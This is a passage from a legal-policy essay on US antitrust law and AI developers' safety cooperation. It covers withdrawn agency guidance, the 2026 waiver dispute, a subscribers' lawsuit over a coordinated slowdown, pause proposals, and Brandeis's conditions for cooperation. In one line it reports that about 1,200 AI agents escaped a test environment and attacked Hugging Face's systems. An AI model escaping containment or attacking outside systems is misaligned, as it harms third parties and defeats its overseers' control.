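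The charge is fairer for the 2000 guidelines. Their 20 percent limit was stricter than the 30 percent presumption Brandeis supported in 1912, but both rested on the idea that cooperation is less dangerous among firms with a small share of the market. Withdrawing the limit removed the clearest protection the agencies offered such firms.

Small firms probably also lose more than large ones when guidance disappears. A national hospital chain can compare pay across its own hospitals and hire antitrust lawyers to review any exchange beyond them. Fifteen rural clinics that want to know what nurses earn nearby may decide not to ask. Court decisions such as *Maple Flooring* still permit many exchanges, but the clinics would have to pay a lawyer to find out whether theirs was permitted. Enforcers who wanted to follow Brandeis could have kept a safety zone for groups with a small combined market share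 and required them to publish their averages.

### Cybersecurity information

The agencies left in place their April 2014 joint statement on sharing information about cyberattacks. It covers technical facts that help companies defend themselves, such as the signature of a malicious program or the internet address an attack came from. The agencies reasoned that such facts differ from prices, output and business plans, and that companies are unlikely to break antitrust law by sharing them if they design the exchange properly. They drew on a 2000 letter in which the Justice Department approved an exchange among electricity companies that was limited to security matters.

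In the 2014 statement, the agencies said they would apply the rule of reason and look at the purpose of the exchange, the kind of information and the likely effect on competition. They set no numerical conditions like those of the health-care zone. They also did not promise to tolerate agreements about what to do with the information. Two AI developers could rely on the statement when warning each other about an attempt to steal their models, but it would not help them defend an agreement to postpone a product until both had better security.

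Congress went further in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempted private companies from the antitrust laws when they share indicators of cyber threats or help each other defend against them. The exemption did not cover price-fixing, market division or exchanges of price information. Congress wrote the act to expire in September 2025 and then extended it for short periods.

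### The inquiry of 2026

On February 23, 2026, the agencies asked the public what new guidance on collaboration should contain. The FTC listed joint licensing, conditions on dealing with competitors, algorithmic pricing, data sharing and cooperation over labor as possible topics. Comments were due by April 24.

In *Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission Seek Public Comment for Guidance*, Ferguson, by then the FTC's chairman, said the previous administration had withdrawn the old guidelines "entirely out of spite and resentment". He offered no evidence of that motive, and he had himself been chairman for 13 months before the inquiry began. Assefi made the more useful point that lawyers need clear rules to keep their clients within the law.

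Most of the published suggestions came from people with a stake in looser or clearer rules. The American Action Forum, a center-right policy institute that generally favors light regulation, recommended in *AI, Algorithmic Pricing, and Information Exchanges* that the agencies address algorithms and AI without prescribing too much. Law firms, which advise the companies that would use safety zones, wrote in articles on Mondaq that the inquiry was a rare chance to influence enforcement, and one said that safety zones were among the things businesses most wanted. The firms also suggested that new guidelines might follow the Trump administration's wider economic policies, including its interest in American dominance in AI. If so, a later administration would have a reason to withdraw them in turn, and a company partway through a long joint project that relied on them would then lose its protection.

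The agencies do not appear to have issued replacement guidelines by December 2026. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, said in *The Prompt* (2026) in July that the agencies were still revising them. On November 17, several antitrust experts in the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) were still asking for guidance on safety cooperation among AI companies. Ferguson had already cast doubt on those companies' requests for an antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Firms with a specific plan could still ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to sue, or ask the FTC for an advisory opinion.

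## AI developers' safety cooperation and the antitrust waiver dispute, 2023–2026

Rival AI developers were cooperating on safety before the agencies began to reconsider their guidance. In July 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that promotes the safe development of the most capable AI models. Amazon and Meta joined later. The Forum funds outside safety research and runs a voluntary information exchange among its members, which it announced in March 2025. Felstead (2025) notes that very few details of the exchange are public in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, a survey of the antitrust questions.

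Some developers also work together directly. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's models, but only on those already released to the public. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that fear of regulators may explain this limit, although companies also have ordinary commercial reasons to hide unfinished products from a rival.

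### What developers say they cannot discuss

The developers' best example is distillation, training one model on the outputs of another. A company that wants to copy a rival's model can open many accounts under false names, send large numbers of prompts and train its own model on the answers. Each developer sees only the accounts on its own service, so a copier who spreads the work over three services may look like an ordinary customer to each. The three developers could catch more copiers by comparing account details and patterns of use.

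Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, testified in 2026 that members had been cautious about even discussing how to identify distillation. Because of antitrust concerns, he said, they "have not had a conversation about how to counter it". He also said distillation had helped cut the American lead over foreign models from 12–18 months to 4–6 months. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, which reports the testimony, adds that employees of leading developers often privately blame their companies' lawyers for the lack of cooperation.

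This is decent evidence of what the lawyers advise, but weaker evidence of what the law forbids. The article was written by people who had drafted a legislative proposal on the subject, and it acknowledges that commercial pressure and personal rivalries also keep the companies from cooperating. Felstead, who favors more protection, thinks courts would probably uphold most safety cooperation. He argues that companies hold back anyway because a lawsuit is expensive even for the winner.

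### Amodei's request

Anthropic asked for guidance on safety cooperation in a 2024 submission to a federal agency. The subject became more urgent in 2026:

- In April the Trump administration promised to help companies coordinate against distillation.
- In June Anthropic's research institute wrote that the world should have the option to slow or pause the development of frontier AI. It expected Anthropic to do so if other leading developers did the same and everyone could verify it.
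- In July about 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment, and hundreds of them attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.
- On July 28 more than 1,200 employees of leading developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fortune (2026), it asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that became necessary. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

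On September 12 Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", which proposed three steps, summarized by the law firm Holland & Knight. First, each developer would give independent evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. Anthropic promised to do this without waiting for anyone else. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits. For example, they might agree that a model able to break into computer systems on its own must pass safety checks before anyone develops it further. They might also limit the computing power used in training, or the use of AI to improve AI. Third, governments would extend the limits to the rest of the world.

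The second step is a pacing agreement, which Amodei acknowledged might be illegal. He wrote that some useful forms of coordination would need government support, and mentioned in a footnote "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions". He wanted officials at least to enable the talks, though he did not think they had to take part.

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI endorsed the essay the same day. Altman said OpenAI would not wait for a waiver, according to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. Three days later, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver. He compared the talks to airlines' cooperation on safety, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*.

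Amodei and Lehane may not have disagreed about the law. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, relaying a Bloomberg report, says the talks appeared to concern safety measures rather than an agreement to slow or stop development. Competitors can probably hold such talks without a waiver, but Amodei wanted one for limits on development itself. The companies' requests may also have grown. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

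### Objections to a waiver

Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said on September 15 that he would be "deeply suspicious" of requests for an antitrust exemption. He thought the companies wanted barriers to protect them from challengers, and said that regulation combined with an exemption sounded like "moat-digging".

If the largest developers agreed that every new model must pass tests costing $20 million, the tests would add 1 percent to the cost of a $2 billion model and 20 percent to the cost of a $100 million one. A small developer that had not signed the agreement could ignore it unless a regulator made the tests compulsory. So Ferguson had good reason to worry about the combination of an industry agreement and regulation, even if the tests are useful.

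PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* says lawmakers and some smaller technology companies shared his concern about strengthening the largest developers. Other objectors included David Sacks, an investor who had advised President Trump on AI, and Aidan Gomez, head of Cohere, a smaller AI developer. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, the anti-monopoly writers Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse.

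The Justice Department was more welcoming. Stanley Woodward, who then ran its Antitrust Division, thought existing law allowed some safety cooperation and mentioned the 2014 statement on cybersecurity as a possible model. He said that anyone from a frontier developer who brought him a concern "would get a meeting", according to Mondaq. The department was also reportedly considering new guidance. But a meeting gives a company no legal protection, and Woodward's successor might take a different view. President Trump had already nominated Adam Candeub to lead the division, according to The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026).

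### The subscribers' lawsuit

On September 18, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. They claim that the companies agreed to slow down, mostly through their public statements of September 12, and that subscribers will therefore get less for their money. They also cite the July statement as a sign that the coordination began earlier. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs do not object to each company slowing down on its own or to the companies asking the government for regulation.

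A hypothetical pause shows how much such a suit might matter. Two developers each have a new model ready in January. Three more months of testing would save each company $300 million in expected accident losses. Waiting costs a company $1 billion in lost customers if its rival releases on time, but only $100 million if both wait. Neither will wait alone, but if both agree to wait, each is $200 million better off.

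Suppose also that the two companies have 10 million subscribers, who would have valued the new model at $5 a month more than the old one. The delay costs them $150 million. Courts triple antitrust damages, so the companies could owe $450 million, more than the $400 million they gain together. If they think they have an even chance of losing, the expected cost is $225 million and they may still go ahead. None of these figures includes the harm accidents would do to outsiders, which is the main reason for a pause. A court would probably not weigh that harm against the subscribers' loss, because the Supreme Court rejected a public-safety defense in the engineers' case of 1978.

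The plaintiffs' harder problem is proving an agreement. Executives who praise the same essay have not necessarily promised each other anything, and courts do not infer a conspiracy merely because competitors behave alike. Giving evaluators access to a company's systems also does not reduce the company's output. But Altman's remark about not waiting for a waiver could suggest that he was ready to coordinate at once, and Lehane confirmed that three of the companies had been talking. The plaintiffs would also need to show that the agreement slowed development, which may be difficult because OpenAI had already paused some training on its own after the Hugging Face attack.

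The early disputes were about procedure. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and invoke arbitration, and the subscribers opposed this in October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). In November, a judge refused to separate the company from the case (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). By early December, the court had apparently not decided whether the alleged agreement was illegal.

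On November 12, four nonprofits filed a second lawsuit with the opposite aim, asking a California state court to stop five developers, including all four defendants in the subscribers' case, from developing or releasing new models. Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building* explains that the suit relies on the state's unfair competition law and accuses the companies of endangering the public. A court order to stop would avoid the antitrust problem because it would not be an agreement among competitors.

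### Four kinds of agreement

The legal risk depends less on whether an agreement concerns safety than on which decisions it takes away from each company.

| Subject | Lower risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|
| Threat data | Warning a rival about accounts that seem to be copying models | Agreeing to cut off the same customers |
| Joint testing | Testing each other's public models | Revealing unreleased capabilities or launch dates to a rival's product managers |
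| Common standards | Publishing a test that each company may use as it likes | Promising not to release a model that fails |
| Conditional pause | Each company decides alone | All must stop when one company's model fails |

Threat data is the easiest case because it resembles the technical information in the 2014 cybersecurity statement. But Meserole's distinction between identifying distillation and countering it makes some legal sense, because a joint decision to refuse service can be an illegal boycott. A company that receives a warning is safer if it decides for itself whether to close the account.

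Joint testing becomes riskier as models get closer to release, which is also when testing is most useful. A rival that examines an unfinished model may work out what its owner plans to sell. Companies could reduce this risk by using an outside evaluator who reports dangerous flaws but not the model's general performance.

Common standards have some support in statute and case law, since courts accept private safety standards that rest on fair procedures and expert judgment. A published test for whether a model helps people make biological weapons would let customers compare products. Amodei's checkpoints would go further and bar a model that failed from the next stage of development.

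A conditional pause is the hardest case. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a detailed scheme in 2023. If a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops work on it and the other developers stop work on similar models. They resume once they have investigated the danger and met agreed safety thresholds. Felstead assesses four versions of the scheme:

- If each developer pauses voluntarily and alone, antitrust law is hardly a concern.
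- If the developers sign a contract with one another, a court may condemn it per se as a restriction of output.
- If each signs separately with the same outside auditor, the scheme is easier to defend, but one company's failed test still stops another company's work.
- If a law requires the pause, obeying it is not a conspiracy.

Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that a pause works only if the companies commit themselves, notify one another, check compliance and punish defectors, and that each of these features helps a plaintiff prove an agreement. A looser arrangement would be easier to defend in court, but the companies would be less likely to keep to it.

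OpenAI's charter raises the same difficulty. In it, OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious rival that comes close to building artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI could lawfully stop competing on its own. But the rival would have to accept its help, and the two would then have an agreement under which OpenAI had left the market.

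### Pauses that serve a joint project

A pause is most likely to be lawful under existing law if it is ancillary, like the baker's promise not to compete with the buyer of his shop. Suppose two developers find that their models share a flaw that lets users obtain instructions for making a pathogen. They pool their engineers for 60 days to repair it and agree not to release an affected model in the meantime, because either might otherwise rush out a half-finished repair. A court could find that this short delay protects their joint work. An agreement to hold back every model for a year would go much further than the repair required.

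This argument gives little support to pacing agreements in general. An agreement to slow down so that safety research and government can catch up has no joint project to protect, unless the companies do some of that research together. Even then, they would have to explain why they could not share the research while still setting their own release dates. Holland & Knight expects courts to view an agreement to slow development collectively very differently from one to invest jointly in safety research while each company chooses its own timetable.

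### Carmakers and clean technology

Governments have acted before against competitors who together slowed a technology. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest American carmakers and their trade association over devices to reduce smog. The companies had agreed in 1955 to share their patents on such devices without charge, which looked like public-spirited cooperation. The government alleged that they had also agreed not to compete in developing the devices and not to install any until all of them were ready.

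In 1964 the carmakers told California that they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models. The state then approved four devices made by outside suppliers, and the carmakers found that they could equip their 1966 models. They settled the federal antitrust case in 1969 without a trial and without admitting wrongdoing. The decree barred them from agreeing to delay pollution controls and from exchanging confidential information about the technology, and it required them to license their patents to others.

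The European Commission reached a full decision in a similar case in 2021. It fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for colluding with Daimler, which escaped a fine by reporting the cartel. All three companies' diesel cars used a fluid called AdBlue to clean the exhaust. Between 2009 and 2014 the companies discussed the technology at regular meetings and agreed on the size of the AdBlue tanks and how far a car should travel between refills. The Commission found that they had avoided competing to clean exhaust better than the law required. It did not object to their common design for the filler neck or their joint work on dosing software.

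Under the European distinction, a common format for reporting test results resembles the filler neck, because each company can still make its model as safe as it likes. An agreement that four weeks of testing is enough resembles the tank size, because it discourages companies from testing more. Developers could reduce this danger by agreeing only on a minimum that each company is free to exceed.

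Neither case settles whether competitors may agree on a pause, because the carmakers allegedly held back safety equipment, whereas AI developers would delay a product until its safety measures were ready. But the European decision supports part of the subscribers' theory, that competitors can harm customers by limiting quality even if they never discuss prices. The smog case also suggests that officials should keep monitoring a safety program after it starts, because the carmakers' patent sharing had a respectable purpose too.

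### Advance protection

Companies with a formal research project can use the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. Congress passed it in 1984 to cover joint research, then extended it to joint production in 1993 and standard-setting bodies in 2004. Under the act, courts must judge qualifying projects by the rule of reason rather than treat them as illegal per se. If the companies notify the Justice Department and the FTC, a plaintiff can recover only actual damages rather than triple damages.

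This would help developers who jointly design safety tests. But the act protects joint ventures only if they have a contract, so it is little use to two engineers who discover a dangerous flaw and want to compare notes right away. It also excludes agreements that restrict how the participants market or distribute their products, so it probably would not cover a promise to delay a release. If the act had applied in the example above, it would have reduced the companies' possible damages from $450 million to $150 million. Felstead suggests amending the act to cover pauses that have a specific safety trigger, a time limit and some form of review.

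Companies can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter on almost any planned agreement, including a pause. The department may decline to take a position, and a letter covers only the plan the companies describe. Subscribers and state attorneys general can still sue, and the department can change its mind. The process often takes months, so it suits a permanent testing program better than an emergency.

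### Guidance and the Banks–Schiff bill

The antitrust experts whom the U.S. Chamber of Commerce questioned in November mostly rejected an exemption but wanted guidance or prompt review letters. One warned that industries had often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another said that neither officials nor courts should weigh safety against lost competition, since the engineers' case arguably forbids it and antitrust agencies lack the expertise. That respondent preferred guidance to a statute because officials can withdraw guidance more easily, but the risk of withdrawal is a disadvantage for a company planning a long pause.

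On December 3 the Justice Department issued a memo that mainly reminded companies of their existing legal duties when they use AI. The department said it would not act as a "general regulator" of AI (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*).

Congress had a more specific proposal. On July 23 Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act with two members of the House. News reports described it as a bill about sharing information, but it would also protect coordinated delays in developing or releasing AI. It covers listed dangers, including help with biological or nuclear weapons, theft of models by China and three other countries, and AI systems that people can no longer oversee or switch off. Its protection has several conditions:

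- A company must prove that it acted in good faith and only to address a listed danger.
- It must have reasonable controls to limit other uses of the information or help it receives.
- It must notify the Justice Department before it joins a coordinated delay.
- The department can still ask a court to stop conduct that violates antitrust law, and a court can stop even a good-faith effort that is likely to make the danger worse.

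Unlike a review letter, this would give companies a defense against private plaintiffs. They would still have to raise it in court, so it might not spare them an expensive lawsuit. The requirement to act only for safety could also be hard to meet. A plaintiff would surely point out that a developer six months behind its rivals gains commercially from any pause, even if it sincerely fears the danger.

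In September, Bloomberg reported, citing one unnamed person, that the bill had become part of the annual defense bill. It does not appear to have become law by early December 2026.

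## Testing AI safety agreements against Brandeis's conditions

Five conditions for cooperation among competitors recur in Brandeis's testimony, the bills he supported and his judicial opinions. He never listed them all in one place, and he stated some more firmly than others.

| Condition | Where it appears | Stated or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| The firms together lack market power | The 30 percent presumption in the 1912 bills; the 1921 hardwood dissent | Stated |
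| Each firm stays free to act alone | The hardwood dissent, which stressed that mills could ignore the association's advice | Stated |
| Buyers, rivals and the government can see what the firms share | The hardwood dissent; his objection to the Gary dinners | Inferred: he counted openness in the mills' favor but never said that secrecy alone made an exchange illegal |
| A public body can review the arrangement | Court review in the 1912 bills; the commission of 1914 | Stated in general; how early and how closely is inferred |
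| Without the agreement, the firms would probably merge or fail | His Senate testimony of 1911; the hardwood dissent | Stated as an argument, inferred as a condition |

Brandeis did not apply these conditions strictly. The Chicago merchants ran the world's leading grain market and gave up their freedom to bid overnight, yet he upheld their rule. In 1933 he voted to let coal producers hand their pricing to a joint agency. So it is fairer to treat the conditions as facts that count for or against an agreement than as a checklist it must pass.

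### The largest developers and the small ones

In September 2026 the investor David Sacks wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic had, by any reasonable measure, a duopoly on the most advanced AI. His post, reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), attacked their interest in an antitrust waiver and gave no figures. Six months earlier Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, had counted at least five frontier developers and seen no concentration problem, according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026).

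Which of them was right hardly matters for Brandeis's purposes, because the 1912 bills added together the shares of the firms that combined. If five developers each had 20 percent of the market, none would reach 30 percent alone, but any two that restrained trade together would have 40 percent. An agreement among all five would cover the whole market.

The largest developers also fail the merger condition. The French technology site Clubic reports that OpenAI and Anthropic filed confidentially for stock market listings in the summer of 2026, at valuations of $1 trillion or more. If their lawyers forbid them to discuss safety with each other, neither company looks likely to respond by selling itself to the other.

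Small developers have a better claim. Gulf News' *Antitrust enforcers concerned many promising AI startups depend heavily on tech giants* shows that officials were already worried about the independence of such firms in 2024, and the cost of safety testing could make them more dependent. Suppose a good set of tests costs $15 million to design and $1 million to run on one model. A developer working alone on a $100 million model adds 16 percent to its costs. If ten developers share the design, each pays $2.5 million, or 2.5 percent. Without the shared tests, some of the ten might sell themselves to a tech giant that already has its own tests. Sharing the design is close to what the printers did with their cost system, and Brandeis would probably have approved.

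### Five agreements

Only the freedom to act alone depends mainly on the kind of agreement, so the rows of this table differ mainly on that condition. Market power and the likelihood of a merger depend on which firms take part, and openness and public review depend on how those firms design the arrangement.

| Agreement | Does each firm stay free? | Among the largest developers | Among small developers |
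|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing incident reports | Yes | Acceptable if the government and smaller rivals also get the reports | Acceptable |
| Joint testing | Yes, if each decides what to do with the results | Doubtful, unless an outsider runs the tests and smaller rivals can use them | Acceptable |
| Common minimum standards | Yes, if a firm may exceed or reject them | Doubtful, even if voluntary | Acceptable if voluntary |
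| Conditional pause | Not after another firm's model fails | Unacceptable unless a public authority controls it | Doubtful |
| Agreed limit on pace | No | Unacceptable | Probably unacceptable |

Nobody can know how Brandeis would have voted, and the entries marked doubtful are the least certain.

Incident reports most resemble the statistics that the hardwood mills shared. A small developer sees few attacks or malfunctions itself, much as a remote mill saw few sales, so it gains the most from other firms' experience. But full openness carries a danger that it did not carry for lumber prices, because attackers could use a report to exploit a flaw that has not been repaired. A sensible compromise would be for developers to send the report to a government body at once and publish it after the repair.

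Anthropic's Project Glasswing shows how hard openness can be in practice. In 2026 Anthropic held back a model called Claude Mythos because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Through the project, Anthropic gave more than 40 companies exclusive access so they could repair their own systems, and the companies agreed to share what they learned. Madhavi Singh argues that the program may violate the Sherman Act. Google could secure its browser before its competitors got the same chance, and the security company CrowdStrike was included while smaller security companies were not. She adds that it was unclear how the members were chosen.

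Under Brandeis's conditions, Glasswing does badly on market power and openness to rivals, but better on freedom, because its members made no promises about their prices or their own products. Giving everyone the model would address these weaknesses, but would also give it to criminals. Singh's proposal is more practical. The Justice Department would use a business review letter to limit how long the exclusive access lasts and to check that members use the model only for security. The department answered requests for these letters quickly during the COVID-19 pandemic, when medical suppliers wanted to work together.

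Singh also worries that the group's best practices could become industry standards that keep other companies out. This risk makes common standards doubtful for the largest developers, even when the standards are voluntary. If the three best-known companies publish a minimum, insurers and large customers may refuse to deal with anyone who does not meet it, whereas ten small developers publishing a standard would not have that influence.

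The effects of a conditional pause depend largely on which activities stop. IFP, a technology policy institute, proposes thresholds for the use of AI to automate AI research. A company that crossed one would have an incentive to move its computing power and staff to safety research, or to developing new applications and serving customers. Subscribers would lose less from this than from a complete halt. If the government supplied the incentive, each company could respond on its own, without an agreement with the others.

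Brandeis's conditions are most lenient toward small developers, whose restraint would do the least good (right-hand column). If ten small companies stop work while the largest continue, the most capable models will still be built just as soon. Small mills could benefit from sharing information regardless of what U.S. Steel did, but a pause is useful only if the most advanced developers join it. The conditions therefore work tolerably well for agreements on testing and information sharing, but poorly for the agreements that have caused the dispute.

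### Neo-Brandeisians on AI cooperation

The two best-known neo-Brandeisian enforcers said in September 2026 that AI companies did not need an exemption. Mondaq reports Lina Khan's view that existing laws can deal with unsafe products and contain no exception for AI. She had taken the same position as chair of the FTC. *FTC Chair Lina Khan Delivers a Warning to Big Tech About A.I.* (Crawford, 2023) reports that she told an audience at Stanford there was no exemption from the antitrust laws. Gulf News reports that in April 2024 she specifically named the laws against collusion and price-fixing.

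A company that releases a dangerous product can face regulators and lawsuits, as Khan points out. But lawsuits mostly come after the harm, and a company cannot pay more than it is worth. If a developer worth $1 trillion caused $5 trillion of damage, it could compensate its victims for at most a fifth of their losses. Its owners would therefore have too little reason to be careful, even if courts worked perfectly.

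Jonathan Kanter said that AI companies could deliver safe products without coordinating. According to Mondaq, he added that legitimate cooperation on safety needs no exemption "because the antitrust laws don't prohibit that kind of work". That is probably true of warnings about attacks and most joint testing, but it is less reassuring to companies because Kanter's division withdrew the published conditions for information exchanges and helped to withdraw the guidelines on collaboration. He may think lawyers can work out what is legitimate from the case law. Large developers can pay lawyers to try, but a developer with thirty employees may give up.

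According to Clubic, John Bergmayer, a lawyer at the consumer group Public Knowledge, thinks the companies made their plan harder to defend by talking about a slowdown, because antitrust economists look first at whether an agreement reduces output and only then at its motive. The companies could have emphasized writing safety procedures together and treated later releases as a consequence. This is sound legal advice, because courts tolerate restraints that serve a larger lawful project. But it would not have impressed Brandeis if the procedures were only a label for a six-month delay, because the delay would be just as long.

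Hanley and Rao call the companies' request a ruse, but they accept that safety talks should take place. They describe their advice on how to structure the talks as a stopgap until Washington has "real leadership". Their position is closer to Kanter's than it sounds, because they object to an exemption, and to companies that would use one to govern themselves, but not to every conversation between rivals.

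None of these critics would give small developers the latitude that the neo-Brandeisians would give drivers or news publishers. Aidan Gomez, who runs a smaller developer, Cohere, did not ask for it either. According to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, he wrote that the rules for such an important technology could not come from "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver". Gomez has an interest in the matter because he competes with those companies, but Brandeis made much the same complaint about the Steel Trust and Roosevelt's commission.

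### The case for letting large developers agree

Brandeis's work gives supporters of a pacing agreement some help. A judge who followed his 1918 opinion would ask what evil the developers were trying to cure, and the answer would include the July attack on Hugging Face. But the 1978 engineers' decision probably excludes such evidence about safety.

The government has also supervised industry rules before, at the FTC's trade practice conferences. A conference on AI testing could give a vote to people outside the industry, which the earlier conferences did not. Under Paul's theory, the right to coordinate is a public resource, which the government could assign even to very large firms if the public benefited.

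David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, makes a bolder argument. According to Clubic, he claims that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and promote competition, and that the law on ancillary restraints protects them. Whether he is right about output depends on whose losses a court counts.

Suppose a pause costs AI customers $25 billion and lowers the chance of a major accident by one percentage point. The accident would cost those customers $1 trillion, by shutting down the services they rely on, and everyone else $5 trillion. On average, the pause saves the customers $10 billion and everyone else $50 billion. Net of the pause's cost, society as a whole gains $35 billion, but the customers lose $15 billion. A court that looks only at the market for AI services would therefore condemn an agreement that is worth having. The one-percentage-point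 figure is also a guess, which the companies' own experts would supply.

### Ruinous prices and harm to outsiders

Brandeis defended agreements meant to save firms from their own losses. If twenty mills sell below cost, their owners and workers suffer until enough mills close. An AI accident could injure people who never dealt with any developer, and competition would not correct the problem. A company that skips a month of tests may win customers by releasing first, while strangers bear most of the added risk.

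This difference makes the case for some limit on AI developers stronger than the case for a limit on price-cutting was, but it weakens the case for letting the companies choose the limit. Furniture makers would have noticed and complained if the mills had set their prices too high. If developers agree to test too little, they all save money, and the people at risk may learn of it only after an accident. Roger Alford, a law professor and former official in the antitrust division, warns in Clubic that a joint decision not to deploy safety measures could count as fixing quality, as it did for the European carmakers.

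So the best reason for an agreement is also a reason to give outsiders a say in it. OpenAI seems to accept this, since its *a blueprint for a federal framework* says that representative government, not private companies acting alone, should decide how society manages the risks of frontier AI. One expert who answered the U.S. Chamber of Commerce more bluntly wanted regulation before release, arguing that the major developers had already shown that safety did not govern their incentives.

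The strongest Brandeisian objection concerns political power as well as safety. Brandeis thought that companies with great economic power would use it in politics. If four or five of them could lawfully decide when a new technology arrives, they would hold a power that normally belongs to legislatures, even if they used it well. In 1935 he joined the Supreme Court's decision that trade associations' knowledge of their industries did not entitle Congress to give them lawmaking power. AI developers have an even stronger claim to know their industry best, so officials would find it hard to contradict them.

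### Waiting for the government

One objection is that the government may not act in time. Felstead argued in Lawfare that the mere prospect of an antitrust case deters cautious companies from cooperating, in an industry where competition already rewards cutting corners on safety. According to Clubic, an investigation could last years and require millions of pages of documents even if officials found nothing wrong.

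Sacks answered that the companies should slow down individually, since that requires no permission. He added that they faced lawsuits over damaging cyberattacks and that customers avoid unpredictable models, so caution might even be profitable. This fits Brandeis's condition that each firm stay free to act. But Alford attributes the request for an exemption to the companies' fear of slowing down alone while rivals continue at full speed, and individual caution does not remove that fear. Sacks was also inconsistent: in the post that Townhall reproduces, he told the companies to stop pretending that they needed permission to form a cartel, then said that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it". An agreement between two companies with a duopoly is the kind the Sherman Act covers most clearly.

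Brandeis's hardwood dissent suggests a more limited way to fill the gap. He saw nothing wrong with the mills collecting statistics that the government did not publish for their trade. By the same reasoning, developers could run an incident exchange until a public agency takes it over. This reasoning does not justify a pause, because each mill remained free to ignore the information, whereas a pause would take the place of a law that the government has not passed.

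### Supervision by a state

Two 2026 articles propose that states step in. One is ProMarket's *States Can Facilitate an AI Slowdown Without the Federal Government*. In the other, *Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue that state governments already have the authority to let AI companies coordinate on safety without breaking federal antitrust law.

The legal basis is Parker immunity, which comes from a 1943 Supreme Court case about raisins and also protects collective bargaining by drivers in Massachusetts and California. California let growers propose a plan, subject to state officials' approval, that kept part of the crop off the market to support the price. Nearly all the raisins Americans ate came from the region covered by the plan, so shoppers in other states paid for it too. The Court upheld the plan because the state had adopted and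 enforced it, and the Sherman Act did not forbid what a state did as a government. Several leading AI developers are also headquartered in California and sell to the whole country.

The immunity also depends on real supervision, so a state could not make a pause legal just by announcing that it was. In the 2015 North Carolina dentists case, the Court required supervisors who review the substance of a decision, have the power to veto or change it, and do not compete in the market themselves. An AI pause would need officials who can understand the evidence that a model is dangerous, decide whether it justifies stopping other companies' work, and end the pause when the danger has passed.

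A pause imposed by a public body comes closer to Brandeis's conditions than a private agreement does, because the public body would control the restraint and could publish its reasons. Brandeis also thought states should be free to experiment. But AI developers could ask for a pause that suits whoever is ahead, much as Oklahoma's ice sellers asked for their licensing law.

The supervision would be difficult even for honest officials. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes a system that would reward companies for lowering their assessed risk. This might lead them, for example, to agree on methods ten times less efficient but safer. The project admits that the system would be vulnerable to malicious or incompetent government, because judgments of risk are subjective. The officials who approved more than 500 industry codes between 1933 and 1935 had easier questions to answer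 but still depended on the industries for information.

The word "any" in Feldman and colleagues' title points to another problem, the race between states toward lax rules that Brandeis described in the Florida chain-store case. If any state can exempt a safety agreement, developers will prefer a state that asks few questions. Such an exemption would also protect them only from federal antitrust law, so other states could try to sue under their own statutes. Congress could also override the exemption.
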